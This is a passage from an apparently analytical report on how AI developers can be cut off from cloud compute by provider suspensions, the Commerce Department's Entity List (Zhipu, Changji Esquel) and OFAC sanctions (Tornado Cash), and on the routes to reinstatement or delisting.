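Still, a personal contact can help because an account manager already knows that the customer is a real business, does not need it to log in to prove its identity, and can find the colleague who has the power to lift the suspension. The community manager who answered Khaled_m said that paid support staff can usually check on an appeal but often cannot overturn the decision. In *Google Cloud project suspension appeal* (2025), one customer reported being unable to open a support case at all, because every attempt led back to the page about the suspension.

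Customers without an account manager often turn to publicity. SSLMate and Belo both regained access soon after they complained in public, though neither Google nor Anthropic has said that this was the reason. In 2016, a company called CareSet lost its Google cloud services for a day. Google restored them quickly once CareSet's blog post had spread on Twitter, according to Fortune (2016). CareSet then found that its own configuration error had let outsiders misuse some of its sites, so Google had a reason for the suspension.

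Publicity is a poor way to decide which appeals come first, because it favors customers who can attract attention over those with the best case. It is also risky for an AI developer accused of something dangerous, since a public argument about whether its model helps build weapons could scare off other providers, as AWS's accusations may have done to Parler.

Giving every customer an account manager would be expensive, and many blocked accounts belong to fraudsters and spammers who would waste reviewers' time. But providers could reserve fast review for customers with a verified identity and a record of paying their bills. A startup that spends $5,000 a month could qualify, as could one that spends $2 million. An employee could then review the case before the suspension, as Google promised some customers in 2018.

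### Damage that outlasts the mistake

Even the fastest review would not have prevented most of Railway's outage. Railway's users could not retrieve their database backups while its dashboard was offline. InfoQ reported that one business customer told other programmers it had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. SSLMate began moving its internet domains away from Google after the first suspension. After the third, Ayer concluded that SSLMate could no longer rely on Google for anything important, although the alternatives were either less secure or harder for customers to set up.

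A 19-minute suspension could set back an AI developer's training by much more than 19 minutes. The developer would lose any unsaved work, and its engineers would need time to restart and test a system that might include thousands of chips. If the developer had not reserved those chips, another customer might have taken them. Neither Railway nor Ayer reported receiving any compensation, and standard cloud contracts tend to exclude compensation for the largest losses, as AWS's does.

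Providers can limit this damage by restricting accounts partially at first. If Google's concern was cryptocurrency mining, it could have stopped suspicious accounts from starting new machines, left the existing ones running and phoned its larger customers. Some miners would have kept mining for another hour or two at Google's expense. That delay would be hard to accept during a cyberattack, but mining mostly wastes money and electricity. When a provider must stop everything, it can keep the disks and network settings ready to restart, and assign engineers to the recovery as soon as it finds the mistake.

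## The Entity List: how a company is added and how it gets off

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, publishes the Entity List. Each entry specifies which American goods, software and technology an exporter needs a license to send to the listed company. For the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, the license requirement covers everything BIS regulates. A wrongly listed company has to persuade as many as five federal departments to remove it, and it stays on the list while they decide. By comparison, Google lifted its mistaken suspension of Railway in about 19 minutes.

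### The standard for listing

The current standard dates from August 2008. Officials may list a foreign company if "specific and articulable facts" give them good reason to think that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) explains that the company need not have broken any US law or handled any American goods. It gives five examples of conduct that could justify a listing, including support for terrorists and obstruction of an official check on how a buyer uses US goods. None mentions AI, but BIS made clear that they are only examples.

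The standard doesn't apply to US companies, so the Entity List affects an American AI developer mainly through its foreign subsidiaries and customers.

Before BIS adopted the standard, it invited public comments, and several people asked for tighter limits. One wanted to protect companies that obey their own countries' laws. BIS answered that this would defeat the purpose. Another, who had worked on export licenses in government, warned that much of the intelligence used in licensing was poor or out of date. He or she proposed that officials use only intelligence less than two years old and certified by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS refused because this limit might exclude reliable information, and it trusted officials to judge each report on its merits.

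An old report can still be accurate, but officials judge its reliability without hearing from the company, which is often best placed to spot a mistake. When a commenter warned of capricious decisions, BIS pointed to safeguards that operate inside the government: the factual standard, the number of departments involved and their right to challenge one another's decisions.

### How the committee votes

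The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the list and which come off. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department can propose a company. The committee then votes within 30 days, unless all the members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

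This difference makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose four departments are voting on a company that does not belong on the list, and each has an 80% chance of recognizing this. If they judge independently, at least three will be right about 82% of the time, but all four will be right only about 41% of the time. Real departments share information and influence one another, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

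A department that loses a vote can take the matter to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. The committee and the board decide by majority, so if Energy alone blocked a removal, Commerce could appeal and win. The company has no right to appeal, so it needs a department willing to do so on its behalf.

The company has no part in the original decision either. The procedure includes no warning or hearing, and a listing can take effect the day BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A company could use advance notice to stockpile chips, which is a good reason not to give it. But that doesn't explain why the committee need not hear the company promptly afterwards, when stockpiling is no longer possible.

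The government can hold back a listing for political reasons even after the committee has voted for it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the committee had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The Trump administration had still not listed them in June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. A State Department official has accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and a cautious cloud provider might turn it away for that reason, but DeepSeek cannot ask for removal because it is not on the list.

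### Zhipu's one-sentence explanation

BIS added Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on January 16, 2025. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and develops the GLM family of language models. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covered ten companies in the group and gave one sentence of explanation for all of them, stating that they advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It named no project, contract or military customer. Exporters now need a license to send these companies anything that BIS regulates, and BIS refuses license applications by default.

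Zhipu issued a statement about the decision on January 15, so it may have had a day's notice. Goods already in transit could still enter without a new license if they arrived before February 18.

In the statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, the company strongly opposed the decision and called it factually baseless. It described its models and products but did not discuss any work for the military. BIS had given no details of the accusation, so Zhipu could hardly rebut it in detail. Zhipu had signed international AI safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, but these did not help because the standard for listing concerns American interests, and a company can act against those even if it tests its models carefully.

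Zhipu added that the listing would not materially affect its business because it had its own technology. This statement was presumably meant to reassure customers, but it would be a problem for Zhipu in court, since a similar admission weakened Parler's case for an injunction.

Zhipu still appears to be on the list, and it has continued to develop new models. Its next one, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026 but may not arrive until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay partly to new US limits on the use of data centers outside China, and partly to efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Neither obstacle comes from the Entity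 List, so the listing seems to have left Zhipu some access to foreign computing power for almost two years.

### Cloud access after a listing

Zhipu could rent compute abroad because the Entity List restricts exports, and BIS has not treated cloud computing as an export. The chips stay in the provider's data center, and the customer only sends instructions and receives results. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, wrote with two colleagues in January 2026 that cloud companies have relied on this view for nearly twenty years. An American provider could therefore rent chips to a listed company without a license. It would need one to ship the company the same chips or a server, or to let the company download software that its entry covers.

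Listed companies' freedom to rent chips is shrinking. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to chips. In November BIS introduced a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a listed AI developer from Canada, for example, could still rent chips.

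But a cloud provider may well refuse to serve a listed company. BIS has warned that transactions "of any nature" with a listed company raise a red flag and that US companies should be cautious, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021). That phrase is broad enough to include cloud services, which encourages providers to refuse more business than the law requires. A provider's contract may also give it a reason to refuse, as AWS's does.

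A listing can therefore shut a developer out of cloud services that it is legally allowed to buy. BIS could help by publishing guidance on what a listed company can still rent, but it may prefer not to, because the uncertainty puts more pressure on the company.

A developer that merely shares a name with a listed company has no entry of its own for BIS to remove. Its best hope is to show the provider that its address and owners differ from the listed company's.

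### Asking for removal

A company that is on the list can ask for its entry to be removed or changed under section 744.16 of the export regulations. The procedure has six steps:

1. The company writes to the committee's chair, in English, and gives its reasons.
2. BIS reviews the request internally, with no deadline.
3. The chair sends the request to the member departments, which have 30 days to vote unless they all agree to postpone.
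4. A department that disagrees with the result may appeal to the more senior bodies, which takes additional time.
5. A senior BIS official sends the company the decision in writing.
6. If the answer is yes, BIS publishes the removal in the Federal Register.

The license requirements remain in force until that last step, according to BIS. The company gets no interim relief, however strong its case looks.

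BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that preparing a request takes about 15 hours. That might be enough for a company that can prove BIS confused it with another, but it seems very low for one in Zhipu's position, which would first have to work out what BIS thinks it did.

The decision letter must state the result and that it is final, but it does not have to give reasons. The company cannot use the ordinary procedure for appealing BIS decisions to a more senior Commerce Department official. It can presumably apply again, since nothing in the procedure forbids this, but without reasons it won't know what to change.

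The committee is also supposed to review the whole list without waiting for requests. BIS describes this review as annual and says it includes research into whether the original grounds still apply and whether names and addresses are correct. In principle, the review should catch a mistaken identity within about a year. But the departments that approved the listing also conduct the review, and the company has no formal role in it.

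### Sandvine and other removals

Sandvine, a Canadian company that sells equipment for inspecting internet traffic, got off the list in about eight months. BIS listed it in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products for mass surveillance and censorship. In September, Sandvine announced that it was leaving 56 countries it considered undemocratic. BIS removed it in October, citing its reforms.

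Sandvine got off the Entity List by changing its business, and did not have to show that BIS had been wrong. It could do this because BIS had told it which product and which government it objected to, and because the company could survive without those sales. Zhipu would find this much harder, because BIS objected to its research on advanced AI, which is most of what it does, and never identified a customer it could drop. A company that BIS listed by mistake has no bad conduct to give up, so at best it could abandon some lawful business as a gesture.

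Foreign policy can also get a company off the list. The Federal Register notice that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organizations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. The committee had received information through the removal procedure, but its published explanation was mainly about closer energy cooperation with India. An AI developer in a country with which the United States wants closer ties may have a better chance of removal than an equally innocent developer elsewhere.

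A large American company got a much faster response. In October 2025, BIS listed Chinese subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, a distributor of electronic parts, after components they had supplied turned up in drones. Arrow had BIS's permission to resume normal business within ten days of taking action, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025). Officials can evidently move faster than the 30-day period for a vote when they want to. Few AI startups could expect the same attention, just as few of Google's customers can call an account manager as Railway did.

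At least three published rules took companies off the list between October 2024 and November 2025: Sandvine's, the Indian one and another that removed a single Chinese company. A request's chance of success can't be worked out from these rules, because BIS has to publish removals but answers unsuccessful companies by letter. The Federal Register therefore doesn't show how many requests BIS refused or how long they took. Even when BIS grants a request, it may give little explanation. In its summary of one removal, it gave no reason except that the committee had approved the request.

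### Changji Esquel in court

A company that can't persuade the committee to remove it can sue, but Congress has left judges very little to review. Changji Esquel, which runs a cotton spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, tested the limits of that review. BIS listed it in July 2020, saying it used forced labor by members of Muslim minorities. Changji denied this and asked for removal. It was still on the list a year later, when it sued with its Hong Kong parent company.

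On July 31, 2021, less than four weeks after the lawsuit began, the committee decided to remove Changji from the list on certain conditions, which neither court that heard the case described. The two sides postponed a court hearing. But Changji remained on the list because BIS did not publish the removal, and the government would not say when BIS might do so. At the end of August, the parent company announced that it had failed to reach a resolution with the Commerce Department, according to Just Style.

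A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack enough evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs the Entity List, excludes this kind of review. Changji could therefore argue only that BIS had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, and had to show that BIS had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) repeats an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in football.

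In one of its two arguments, Changji pointed out that the section of the statute that creates the list refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not to human rights. The court replied that another section lets the Commerce Department take any other lawful action needed to carry out the statute, whose aims include protecting human rights. BIS won on this point because Congress had not clearly forbidden the listing.

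Changji's other argument, which matters more to a company listed by mistake, was that BIS had never produced the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. Judge Reggie Walton, who heard the case first, found nothing in the regulation requiring BIS to disclose those facts to the company. He also declined to weigh Changji's evidence of clean audits, holding that Congress had excluded that kind of review. The D.C. Circuit agreed in July 2022. It doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an ultra vires claim, and it held that such a claim does not allow a court to examine how well the evidence supports a listing.

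Suppose BIS mistook an AI startup for an army contractor with a similar name. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the startup could show a judge that the evidence concerned somebody else. Under the approach in *Changji*, the judge would probably not look at the evidence, because a factual mistake does not violate a clear limit in the statute. The Supreme Court also took a narrow view of ultra vires claims in 2025, in a case about nuclear waste storage, so such claims are unlikely to become easier to win.

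Changji also claimed that BIS had denied it due process, but it did not use this argument when it asked for an injunction, so neither court ruled on it. A constitutional claim may be the best option for a listed developer with property in the United States. The 2018 statute does not expressly bar such claims, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar them. But winning might bring only a better explanation and a chance to reply, as it did for Hesai.

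Waiting for the committee before suing can also weaken a company's case. The government argued that an injunction a year after the listing would change the status quo rather than preserve it. Walton was inclined to agree about the effect of the delay, although the delay did not change the legal test.

Listings can depend on secret intelligence or on relations with another country, and judges have little expertise in either. These are serious reasons to keep judges out of export controls, but whether BIS has identified the right company is an ordinary question of fact. Courts do examine evidence in disputes over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and Garcia considered DJI's objections to the evidence against it. Congress could allow the same review of the Entity List, since national security evidently doesn't require shutting courts out completely.

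### Companies covered through an owner or an address

A listing normally covers only the companies it names, which is why BIS had to list ten members of the Zhipu group separately. BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with a rule on affiliates, which extended the restrictions to any unlisted foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies.

Under this rule, BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners, so the restrictions apply to an AI developer if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a developer, the listed company has an indirect stake of only 25% in the developer, but the restrictions cover the holding company and therefore the developer.

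A provider that follows such a rule has to check who owns each customer as well as whether the customer's name is on the list. Ownership records are often incomplete or out of date, so the provider could refuse a developer because a database still shows a listed shareholder that sold its stake last month.

Under the rule, a subsidiary's only remedy is to request a change to its owner's entry that excludes the subsidiary from the restrictions. According to BIS, the request follows the same procedure as a removal request and needs the same unanimous vote. This could help a developer that operates independently of its owner. It would do little for a developer that a provider has wrongly classified as a subsidiary, because the supposed owner's entry would contain nothing to correct.

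As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for one year in November 2025, after trade talks with China, and has since extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. The right to request an exclusion is also suspended. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so the status of thousands of subsidiaries may depend on negotiations unrelated to them.

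BIS filed the extension on November 5, four days before the suspension was due to end. Until then, providers could not be sure whether the rule would return the following week, and the same could happen in January. A provider considering a year-long contract with a partly Chinese-owned developer might refuse now to avoid the risk, even though the rule is suspended and may never apply to cloud services.

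BIS can also list an address without naming anyone there, for instance when several listed companies use it. Exporters then need a license to supply any company at that address, which could include an AI startup that registered its office in the same building. The owner or operator of the address can ask for its removal, but the regulation gives ordinary tenants no such right, so the startup's quickest solution may be to move.

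## The Treasury sanctions list: Tornado Cash and the delisting petition

An American provider can still rent some computing power to a company on the Entity List, but it cannot do any business with a company on the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN List). The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that runs US sanctions, decides who goes on the SDN List and who comes off. OFAC's best-known dispute over software concerns Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. Tornado Cash stayed on the list for 31 months and came off after its users won a lawsuit.

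### What a listing bars

An SDN listing freezes all property the listed party has in the United States or under the control of anyone there, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Goetz v. Gacki*, a 2025 decision about a gold trader. The ban on doing business with the listed party applies to an American company wherever its data centers are, so it cannot avoid the ban by serving the customer from Singapore.

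OFAC's broad definition of property includes "services of any nature whatsoever" and "contracts of any nature whatsoever", as Willett (2024) noted in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court's decision in the Tornado Cash case. A cloud contract easily fits this definition, so the provider has to close the account and hold on to any prepaid credit and, most likely, the customer's stored files. AWS promised to help Parler move its data elsewhere, but a provider would probably need a license from OFAC to do the same for a customer on the SDN List.

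Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*, a guide for listed parties, describes the effects of BIS's lists, including the Entity List, as "much more limited" than those of an SDN listing. An SDN listing also covers any company at least 50 percent owned by the listed party (Sayre 2017). A developer half-owned by a sanctioned investor is therefore off limits, even if it isn't on any list itself. BIS has suspended its similar rule for the Entity List, but OFAC's remains in force.

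Foreign cloud providers have reason to be careful too. The two presidential orders that OFAC used against Tornado Cash also let it list anyone who gives "technological support" to the activities those orders target, which include major cyberattacks and North Korea's weapons programs. If a developer were listed for helping North Korean hackers, a French company that rented chips to that developer could be listed too.

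### Filing a petition

A listed party can ask OFAC to reconsider by filing a delisting petition under section 501.807 of the sanctions regulations. The party may argue that OFAC had too little basis for the listing or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. It can also propose remedies, such as reorganizing the company or replacing an executive.

Until 2026, petitioners sent their arguments by email in whatever form they liked, and OFAC followed up with rounds of questions. On June 29, OFAC (2026) opened an online Reconsideration Portal to collect the necessary information at the start. The regulation still requires email, but in OFAC's *Best Practices for Delisting Petitions* the agency asks petitioners to use only the portal. A petition now goes through these stages, according to Global Sanctions and OFAC:

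| Stage | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy document (optional) | The listed party asks for unclassified information behind the listing | None published |
| Petition | The party submits its arguments, evidence and identity documents | At any time |
| First check | OFAC checks that the petition is complete and issues a Petition ID | 7 to 10 business days |
| Questionnaires | OFAC sends one or more sets of questions | The first usually comes within 90 days |
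| Full review | OFAC reinvestigates and may consult other agencies | No limit |
| Decision | OFAC grants or denies the petition in writing | No deadline |
| New petition | After a denial, the party tries again with new arguments or evidence | At any time |

On its portal, OFAC defines the courtesy document as a list of sources that identifies unclassified information supporting the listing, though Global Sanctions describes it as a redacted summary of OFAC's evidence. A list of sources might reveal that OFAC relied on a newspaper article, which the company could look up and rebut, but it wouldn't necessarily show which sentence in the article OFAC believed. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned that OFAC rarely discloses much useful information this way, and that requesting the document may make it harder to get a fuller set of records under the Freedom of Information Act (*From Designation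 to Delisting*, 2026).

According to Troutman, petitioners often learn more from OFAC's questionnaires, but these arrive only after they have filed. Troutman also advises clients not to file until they understand the accusation and have their evidence ready. That advice is hard for an innocent company to follow, because filing may be the best way to understand the accusation.

The petitioner has the burden of proof and must answer every ground for the listing. If OFAC used two presidential orders, or two criteria in the same order, it expects the petition to address both. When the evidence is secret, Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) suggests that petitioners may need to concentrate on public information and on what has changed since the listing. This advice is much more useful to a company that has something to change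 than to one that OFAC listed by mistake.

Even large companies can get off the sanctions list by restructuring. In 2018, OFAC agreed to remove the Russian metals and energy companies EN+, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo in return for far-reaching changes to their corporate governance. An AI developer with a sanctioned majority shareholder could try similar changes, but it should speak to OFAC first, because selling shares to get off the list can itself violate sanctions.

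A denied petitioner usually gets a fuller explanation from OFAC than from BIS, whose letter need not give reasons. OFAC's regulation requires only "a written decision", but in practice OFAC explains its denials, according to Morgan Lewis. The petitioner can apply again, though OFAC may deny a petition that contains nothing new by referring to its earlier decision (OFAC 2026). OFAC reviews its own listings throughout, whereas some people on United Nations sanctions lists can turn to an independent reviewer.

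The party remains on the list while OFAC considers the petition. In the meantime, OFAC can license particular transactions, so a developer could ask for permission to download its weights or keep paying for storage. Such a license could serve as interim relief, much like a BIS license for a particular export to a company on the Entity List, but OFAC doesn't have to grant one.

### Numbers and waiting times

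OFAC expects about 300 petitions a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a filing that agencies must make before they collect information from the public. It estimates that a petition takes three hours to prepare, which comes to $218 at $72.67 an hour for a lawyer's time. The estimate may cover the time needed to fill in the form, but not the cost of building a case against the US government. An OFAC officer spends about an hour on the first review, though it can take from 15 minutes to four hours.

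OFAC does not appear to publish how many petitions it grants. When it invited comments on the portal, one of the two people who responded asked it to add statistics on outcomes and workload. OFAC replied that it could not adopt every suggestion because of technological and budget limits. Some suggestions, such as letting petitioners track their cases online, would require new software, but OFAC could count the results of 300 petitions without it.

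Troutman estimated that a final decision often takes well over a year and sometimes several years. Alain Goetz, the gold trader in the 2025 case, waited 15 months for his. OFAC listed him in March 2022 for supporting armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by trading gold from areas they controlled. He objected by letter the same day and sued a month later, but OFAC did not agree to treat the letter as a petition until December. It then sent him questionnaires and denied the petition in June 2023.

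OFAC had dropped one of its three grounds for listing Goetz because he no longer ran the gold refinery he had founded, but it kept him on the list on the other two. In July 2023 he offered to make a public statement about conflict gold, donate money and support campaigns for more transparent supply chains. OFAC asked for details, got few, and denied this second petition in March 2024. The court upheld that denial a year later.

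The court found strong evidence against Goetz, and his own papers showed that he had sold almost all his shares in the refinery to another company he owned, so his case isn't a false positive. But an innocent company would have had to go through the same stages, and three years is longer than most AI models stay competitive.

### Customers mistaken for a listed party

The petition is only for parties that OFAC has sanctioned. OFAC says a company whose name is similar to a sanctioned party's should call its Compliance Hotline instead. The hotline can presumably help establish that the company is not the sanctioned party, but no rule requires a cloud provider to take the customer back afterwards.

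OFAC has a special procedure for releasing property that someone froze because of mistaken identity or a typing error. According to a notice in the Federal Register, OFAC narrowed this procedure in 2024 so that only the person who froze the property can use it. Anyone else has to apply for a license. A developer whose credit and files were frozen by mistake therefore depends on the provider to write to OFAC, identify the developer and explain the error.

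A bank will probably know how to ask OFAC for permission to release frozen property. OFAC expects about 58,000 reports of frozen financial property a year, but only 914 of all other frozen property. Many cloud providers may never have frozen a customer's property under sanctions law, let alone asked to release it. A developer whose property is frozen could help by sending the provider its own registration documents and a draft of the request.

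### How Tornado Cash worked

Cryptocurrency transfers are public. Anyone who can link a wallet to a person can see that person's payments, and Tornado Cash was designed to break this link. A user who wanted to move 100 units of the currency Ether sent them to a shared pool and received a password, which they could later use to withdraw the same amount to a new wallet. If enough other people used the pool, outsiders could not easily tell which deposit matched which withdrawal.

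Programs called smart contracts ran the pools automatically on Ethereum, a public network of computers. The developers could update these programs until 2020, when they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change the pools or switch them off.

Some people used Tornado Cash for lawful reasons. One of the users who later sued had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort anonymously, for fear of Russian hackers. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, used it to launder stolen money. On August 8, 2022, OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List, naming its website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Three months later, OFAC replaced this listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses.

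### GitHub's reaction and OFAC's clarification

GitHub removed the main copy of the Tornado Cash source code and the primary developers' accounts, according to EFF, a digital rights organization. OFAC had not named any of those developers as sanctioned. It was unclear whether "Tornado Cash" meant an organization, the running software or the code itself. EFF asked OFAC to explain and took on the case of a computer science professor who wanted to publish the code.

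GitHub's caution was understandable, because it could have faced penalties for misjudging the listing and risked little by removing too much. But the developers lost their accounts because of a listing that did not name them, so they had no entry of their own to petition OFAC about. A cloud provider could respond to the listing of an AI model in the same way, by suspending everyone who had contributed to its code.

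On September 13, 36 days after the listing, OFAC published answers to common questions. Americans could copy, post, discuss and teach the code, as The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code* reported. They still needed a license to send money through Tornado Cash, according to OFAC's text in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ*. OFAC promised to look favorably on license applications from users whose money was stuck in the pools. GitHub restored the code later that month in read-only form.

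Users of Tornado Cash had sued a few days before OFAC issued this clarification, and Lowenstein Sandler's *OFAC Designates Tornado Cash as a Sanctioned Entity* suggests that OFAC was responding to the lawsuit. The guidance was the quickest correction in the dispute. OFAC could have avoided most of the confusion by publishing the guidance with the listing.

### The lawsuit and the removal

The six users who sued were not on the SDN List themselves. They argued that OFAC had exceeded its powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. They also made constitutional claims but dropped them on appeal after losing in the trial court.

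On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally control a thing and keep others from using it. Nobody could control the pools or keep others out of them. North Korea's hackers could still use them despite the sanctions, because the software kept running for anyone with an internet connection.

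The government also argued that the pools were contracts or services, both of which OFAC's definition includes. The trial court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever inserts money. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, and that a contract needs at least two parties. He also considered the pools a tool for providing a service rather than a service themselves.

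This reasoning does little to help an ordinary AI developer. A developer owns its cloud account, and Willett accepted that a customer can own the right to receive a service, such as trash removal. A developer that has published its model's weights might argue that it no longer controls the copies on other people's computers. But it could still hold a copyright or other rights in the model, and even if it won that argument, it would not get its compute back.

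The Treasury chose not to appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). It told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025, almost four months after the ruling. The removal covered the website and the smart contracts but not Roman Semenov, one of the developers, whom OFAC had listed separately (DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*).

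The Treasury said it had "exercised [its] discretion" to remove Tornado Cash from the list because the case raised new legal and policy questions about sanctions on evolving technology (WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025)). It also argued that the removal gave the users everything they were entitled to and would make their lawsuit moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. The users objected that OFAC could not escape a judgment this way, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. A judgment had practical value for them because an agency that removes a name voluntarily can put it back. In April the trial judge entered judgment for the users and barred the government from enforcing the listing.

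The petition procedure seems to have played no part in this result. It is open to the sanctioned party and to the majority owner of listed property. The users were neither, and the pools had no owner. Holders of a digital token could vote on some aspects of Tornado Cash, and OFAC treated them as the organization behind it, so they might have tried to petition. But they could not have offered the usual remedies, because they had no power to change the pools or keep North Korea out.

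The lawsuit achieved more, but the users waited more than two years for the ruling. They won on a question of law that no petition would have settled. Steptoe's *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions* called the decision a rare loss for OFAC. Most listed parties have to argue about facts, and courts defer to OFAC much more on those.

### How courts review OFAC's evidence

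A company on the SDN List can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which Changji Esquel could not use against BIS. Judges can review whether OFAC's decision was arbitrary and whether substantial evidence supported it, so court review is stronger for the SDN List than for BIS's list, even though the SDN List is harsher.

"Substantial" evidence here means more than a trace, but less than it would take to show that OFAC's accusation is probably true. If OFAC has that much, a judge must uphold its finding even if the judge thinks the evidence tends to point the other way. The D.C. Circuit applied the same approach in *Zevallos v. Obama* (2015), when it upheld OFAC's refusal to delist a Peruvian businessman listed as a drug trafficker. The judges asked only whether the evidence could support OFAC's conclusion, even if it could also support his. They also observed that a listed person can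 ask for removal "as many times as he likes".

OFAC may rely on hearsay, news reports and intelligence. Goetz had bought huge amounts of gold in areas controlled by armed groups, and OFAC inferred that he had supported those groups. Chief Judge James Boasberg found the inference reasonable and said OFAC may keep someone on the list for past conduct alone. He acknowledged that OFAC's public explanation was "a bit thin" but upheld it because he could follow the reasoning.

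Boasberg also read classified evidence that Goetz never saw, and concluded that it was enough by itself to support the listing. This practice is especially risky in a case of mistaken identity. Suppose a secret report about an AI company describes its office in Dubai. The listed startup would know that it has never had an office there, but the judge might not, and the startup would not know to mention it.

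In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed OFAC's decision to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity connected to a Saudi foundation. OFAC had told the charity only one of its three reasons. The court held that OFAC should have given the charity proper notice of its reasons and reduced the harm from using secret evidence, for instance by preparing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. It also held that OFAC had needed a warrant to freeze an American organization's assets. But the court upheld the listing because it concluded that better notice would not have changed the result.

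An unclassified summary could solve the problem of the Dubai office in one sentence. It would describe the accusation itself, while OFAC's courtesy document describes the public sources for it. The D.C. Circuit required something more modest in *Ralls*, access to the unclassified evidence. A foreign developer may not be able to demand either the summary or the evidence, since Boasberg held that Goetz had no due process rights without ties to the United States.

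Courts defer much less when the dispute is about what the law means. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, and Willett relied on that decision in the Tornado Cash case. A listed developer therefore has a stronger case if it can identify a legal limit that OFAC has crossed. If it disputes only the facts, a well-documented petition may be more promising than a lawsuit, because OFAC can reconsider evidence that a judge would have to accept.

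### Removals without reasons

Some parties have left the list much faster than Goetz could have. OFAC listed Antal Rogán, a senior Hungarian official, for corruption in January 2025 and removed him in April. It also lifted sanctions on allies of Myanmar's military government that year, two weeks after the junta reportedly requested this in a letter praising President Trump. The administration has denied that the letter led to the decision. OFAC gave no reason in either case, as critics complained in Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says*.

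The former official was Justyna Gudzowska, who worked on removals at OFAC under President Obama and now runs The Sentry, an organization that investigates corruption. She recalled that several agencies used to examine the evidence and that senior leaders rarely took part. She acknowledged that prominent targets could always hire lobbyists, but she considered the recent removals far more openly political. She also feared that OFAC would become less willing to defend its listings in court, which would encourage anyone with enough money to look for lobbyists close to the administration.

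Gudzowska has an interest in strict enforcement, and The Sentry's own investigations provided some of the evidence against Goetz. The timing of a removal also doesn't prove what caused it. OFAC may have had good reasons, but it published none, so outsiders can't tell a corrected mistake from a favor. A company with a strong petition may reasonably wonder whether to hire a lobbyist instead. Lobbying favors large companies and those with a friendly government behind them. A startup with 20 employees is unlikely to have either advantage, even if OFAC listed it by mistake.

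Congress could require OFAC to give reasons for every removal, as Gudzowska proposed. She called the idea "a double-edged sword", because a statutory procedure might slow removals for people who never belonged on the list. A short public explanation after each removal would avoid most of that delay. It would also show later petitioners what kind of evidence has persuaded OFAC, which they now have to learn from lawyers who have handled other cases.

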